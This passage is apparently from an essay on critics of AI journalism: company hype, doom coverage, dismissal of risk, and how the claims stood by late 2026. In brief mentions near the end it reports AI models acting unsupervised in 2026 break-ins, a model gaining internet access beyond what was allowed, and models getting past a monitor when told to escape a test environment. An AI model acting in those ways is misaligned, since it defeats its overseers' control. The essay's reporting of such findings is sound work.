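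According to Trippenbach and colleagues, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People may have used other search terms for the danger, but the contrast suggests that reports of individual deaths can prompt more interest in regulation than warnings of human extinction.

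AI's low ranking could change quickly. In a discussion of its poll, The Argument's staff compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, one of the staff, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority for voters.

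## What critics say is wrong with AI journalism

Some critics say that reporters repeat whatever AI companies tell them. Others say that reporters spread predictions of doom without asking for evidence, and still others that they ignore or mock a serious danger. Some of these complaints rest on checkable facts, while others depend on how likely the critic thinks a catastrophe is.

### Repeating company claims

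The best-known audit of AI news appeared two months before ChatGPT. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, drew on more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The two Princeton computer scientists sorted the recurring faults into four groups:

| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with people | Describing AI as acting on its own; robot pictures; comparing AI with human intelligence; comparing it with human skills |
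| Exaggerated or false claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with events such as the industrial revolution; unjustified predictions; false claims about what a tool can do; misreported studies; grand language for ordinary functions |
| Interested sources | Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral; reusing publicity phrases |
| Missing limitations | Leaving limitations out; playing them down; attributing them to "skeptics"; ignoring human labour; performance figures without context; calling AI an unknowable black box |

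Their companion essay, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, finds 19 problems in a December 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for marking homework that shut down in May 2022. The feature falsely said that Bakpax's auto-grader "teaches itself how to score". The software compared pupils' answers with correct answers that it had been given. Asking where the correct answers came from would have exposed the mistake, and also the work that teachers did to keep the system running.

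The checklist describes the faults but not how common they are. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, uses content analyses to conclude that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often accept their claims. He cites the British source counts and a Canadian study that found few critical voices in established media. He notes that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI, after which language about danger became more common.

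Some of the checklist's advice is out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan objected to comparisons with human skills because AI tools worked only in a narrow range of settings. One of their examples was a 2019 CNN report that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists, although the software performed only a small part of a diagnosis. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study, published in October 2026, in which an AI system asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. CNN's report was still misleading, because an expert's warning about the poor quality of the research it covered appeared only at the end.

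The advice not to describe AI as acting without human supervision has a similar problem, because AI models did act without supervision in the break-ins of 2026.

Working journalists mostly answer this charge by pointing to better reporting and to a lack of resources. MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a package of articles meant to reset expectations of AI, was a finalist for an online journalism award. In Freethink's article on the AI panic, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that great technology reporting exists but tends to appear in specialist publications. Shallow stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers.

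### Spreading doom without evidence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Freethink article, argues that fear also attracts readers. A Guardian writer said an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the story of Kevin Roose's strange conversation with Bing one of the most-read in New York Times history. These examples show that alarming stories can be popular, but they don't show that editors published them for that reason.

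Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that reporters leave out context. She wants them to explain that many warnings come from two overlapping movements: rationalism, which tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good. She also wants them to name the billionaires who fund groups concerned with existential risk. Researchers could test this complaint by counting how many of the articles that quote such groups also mention their funders. But she also says that the validity of the claims "hardly matters" at this point. It does matter, because a donor's beliefs cannot show whether a warning is true.

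Journalists gave Weiss-Blatt several reasons for negative coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company does not hold anyone accountable. Karen Hao said that long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them. In her view, a reporter can cover a distant danger by starting with present-day evidence.

The criticism became angrier after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) accused the press of hysteria over an unsubstantiated claim. Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) faulted The New York Times for presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Jones complained that interviewers looked aghast but seldom asked for evidence, and Linehan complained that the coverage offered few answers.

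Some journalists did challenge Coxon within two days, including Forlini, whose Fortune article faulted him for offering no remedy. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. These articles do not refute Jones, who wrote that "very few" journalists scrutinised the claims, because only a count of the coverage could settle that.

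The critics made mistakes of their own:

- **Coxon's experience:** Bode dismissed him as someone who had spent four months at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a claim that it was about six weeks, or a few months at most, linking to a post by the AI critic Ed Zitron. Marcus, who also rejects Coxon's forecast, pointed out that he had already worked at OpenAI for more than two years.
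- **What he warned about:** Bode wrote that Coxon expected software to gain "full human-level awareness". The warning that newspapers quoted was about superintelligence, which is a matter of ability. A system would not need to be conscious to cause a catastrophe.
- **The probability:** Jones criticised journalists for parroting round numbers, but gave Evan Hubinger's estimate as 10% when he had said more than 10%.

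Bode and Jones are also less dismissive of catastrophic risk than their titles suggest. Bode accepts that people could use AI to develop biological weapons or disable an energy grid. Jones says the risk of "rogue AI" doing such things is serious, and thinks exaggerated predictions make it harder to see. They mainly dispute the claim that AI may soon kill everyone.

Fast Company Middle East's *POV* lists a "killer drone" story among the mistakes the press made in a single week. In June 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The officer who had told the story then said it was a thought experiment and the simulation had never taken place. Reporters could have checked the story by asking for the date and results of the test.

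### When does a warning serve a company?

Criti-hype is criticism or warning that accepts and spreads a company's inflated claims about how powerful its product is. Jones uses the word more narrowly, for companies that criticise themselves to advertise. An outside critic with nothing to sell can also spread criti-hype by assuming that a product works as well as its maker claims.

To show that a particular warning is criti-hype, a critic first needs evidence that it exaggerates what the technology can do. Independent tests can sometimes provide that evidence when the warning is about what AI can do now, but not when it is a forecast.

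Whether the warning helped the company is a separate question. Jacobin observes that years of talk about extinction have not hurt the AI business. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever, fits that observation. But investors may have bought the shares because of the company's sales and in spite of the warnings. Better evidence would include:

- internal documents in which staff plan a warning as publicity
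- an experiment in which some investors read a company's description with a warning and others read it without one
- a rise in AI companies' share prices, compared with the rest of the market, just after a warning.

Jones also suspects companies of using fear to obtain regulations that burden their rivals. A reporter can investigate this by comparing what a proposed rule would cost the company with what it would cost smaller competitors.

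### Ignoring or mocking the danger

In Transformer's *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, editor Shakeel Hashim makes the opposite complaint, that most journalists respond to the idea of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and consider it a marketing stunt. He compares this with coverage of climate change. After the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988, journalists spent decades giving both sides equal treatment, and Hashim thinks the public and politicians took the problem less seriously as a result.

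The comparison assumes that the warnings from AI researchers are right, as Hansen's were, even though expert opinion on AI is much more divided. Hashim makes a more modest argument that does not depend on the warnings being right. If only the companies think seriously about AGI, they will make decisions for everyone without public scrutiny.

Other writers have named people and articles they consider too dismissive:

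- **Kelsey Piper** criticises Zitron for doubting everything at once, from AI's usefulness to the companies' revenue figures. As quoted in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, she argues that so many doubts make it hard to tell which are plausible.
- ***Another Bad Critique of AI***, as the blog post *Another Bad Critique of AI, in the New York Times* (2026) is called for short, mocks the newspaper for publishing a critic with no relevant training. A lack of training does not show that the critic was wrong, however.
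- **Yascha Mounk**, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, attacks the slogan that AI is "just a stochastic parrot", meaning that it only recombines text it has seen.

The technology journalist Casey Newton divided commentators into people who think AI "is fake and sucks" and people who think it "is real and dangerous". *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk* calls this division reductive and recommends a reply by Gary Marcus. Marcus is a counterexample to the division, since he thinks AI has many real risks but that fear of extinction by 2030 is absurd.

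The journalist Max Read gives the most thorough answer to the charge of neglect in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). He says that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers are not sceptics, and names The New York Times as a major source of hype. Among journalists who are sceptical, some question the technology, while others accept it but doubt that anyone can make money from it.

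Read also argues that "AGI" has no agreed, measurable definition, and that journalists who announce its arrival help companies raise money. In the autumn of 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind were still forecasting different things. The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, while Digg reported Shane Legg's forecast for "Minimal AGI". Readers learn little from a headline that AGI is two years away unless they know which of these the speaker means.

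Hashim's description of journalists was an impression from late 2024, and a survey could test it. The available counts are consistent with either side. About 3% of AI articles from 2022 to 2024 mentioned existential risks, which could seem like neglect or a sensible proportion.

### Checking the claims against late 2026

The past year has settled some of the factual disputes, at least partly.

In December 2025, *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, 2025) said, correctly, that AI progress was not slowing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only repeats its training data, but it does not show that AI will escape human control.

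Jones wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. That was too strong, because AI was already doing part of the work of improving AI. In an August study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, AI agents at Anthropic found ways to reduce ten specific failures in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People still have an important role, however. When Sarah Wang tested newer models in November on choosing the better of two safety proposals, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

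Bode wrote on 24 September that nobody was slowing down. Four days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models because one had gained limited internet access. The pause ended on 1 October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Bode was wrong that nobody was slowing down, but could still be right that the companies' actions make little difference.

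Bode predicted that the warnings would not lead to regulation. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main bills on advanced AI, and the White House agreement of 29 September was voluntary.

Bode's claim that there is "zero evidence" for the danger is fair if it means that nobody has demonstrated a route to extinction or measured its probability, but the fear does have some basis. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models were becoming harder to oversee, and that recent ones more often got past a monitor when testers told them to escape a weak simulated environment. Critics and defenders of the warnings often disagree about whether such evidence counts.

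Other complaints depend partly on how likely the critic thinks catastrophe is, so checking facts alone cannot settle them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million will see a front-page story about it as hysteria, while someone who puts it at one in ten may want it on the front page every day. The same estimate affects whether a critic thinks a story needs a sceptic for balance or distracts from something more important. Critics who make such complaints should state their estimate, so that readers can see how much the complaint depends on it.

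### Standards that critics share

Despite these disagreements, the critics recommend similar habits:

- **Give the evidence behind a claim.** Jones wants journalists to ask for it, and Marcus wants them to separate what a source knows from speculation. Kapoor and Narayanan want performance figures to come with an explanation of how someone calculated them.
- **Disclose interests on every side.** Weiss-Blatt suggests asking who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. The same questions apply to sceptics. Jones, for example, was writing for Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI companies and was organising a march.
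- **Define the terms.** Read wants reporters to say exactly what they mean instead of borrowing the industry's language. Weiss-Blatt asks them to explain what AI can and cannot do.
- **Put limitations where readers will see them.** Kapoor and Narayanan object to leaving the most important caveat until the end. This applies equally to a product launch and to an alarming test in a fictional company.
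- **Look beyond the company's account.** A guide by Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, which Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* summarises, tells reporters to question the data and look into a company's labour practices.
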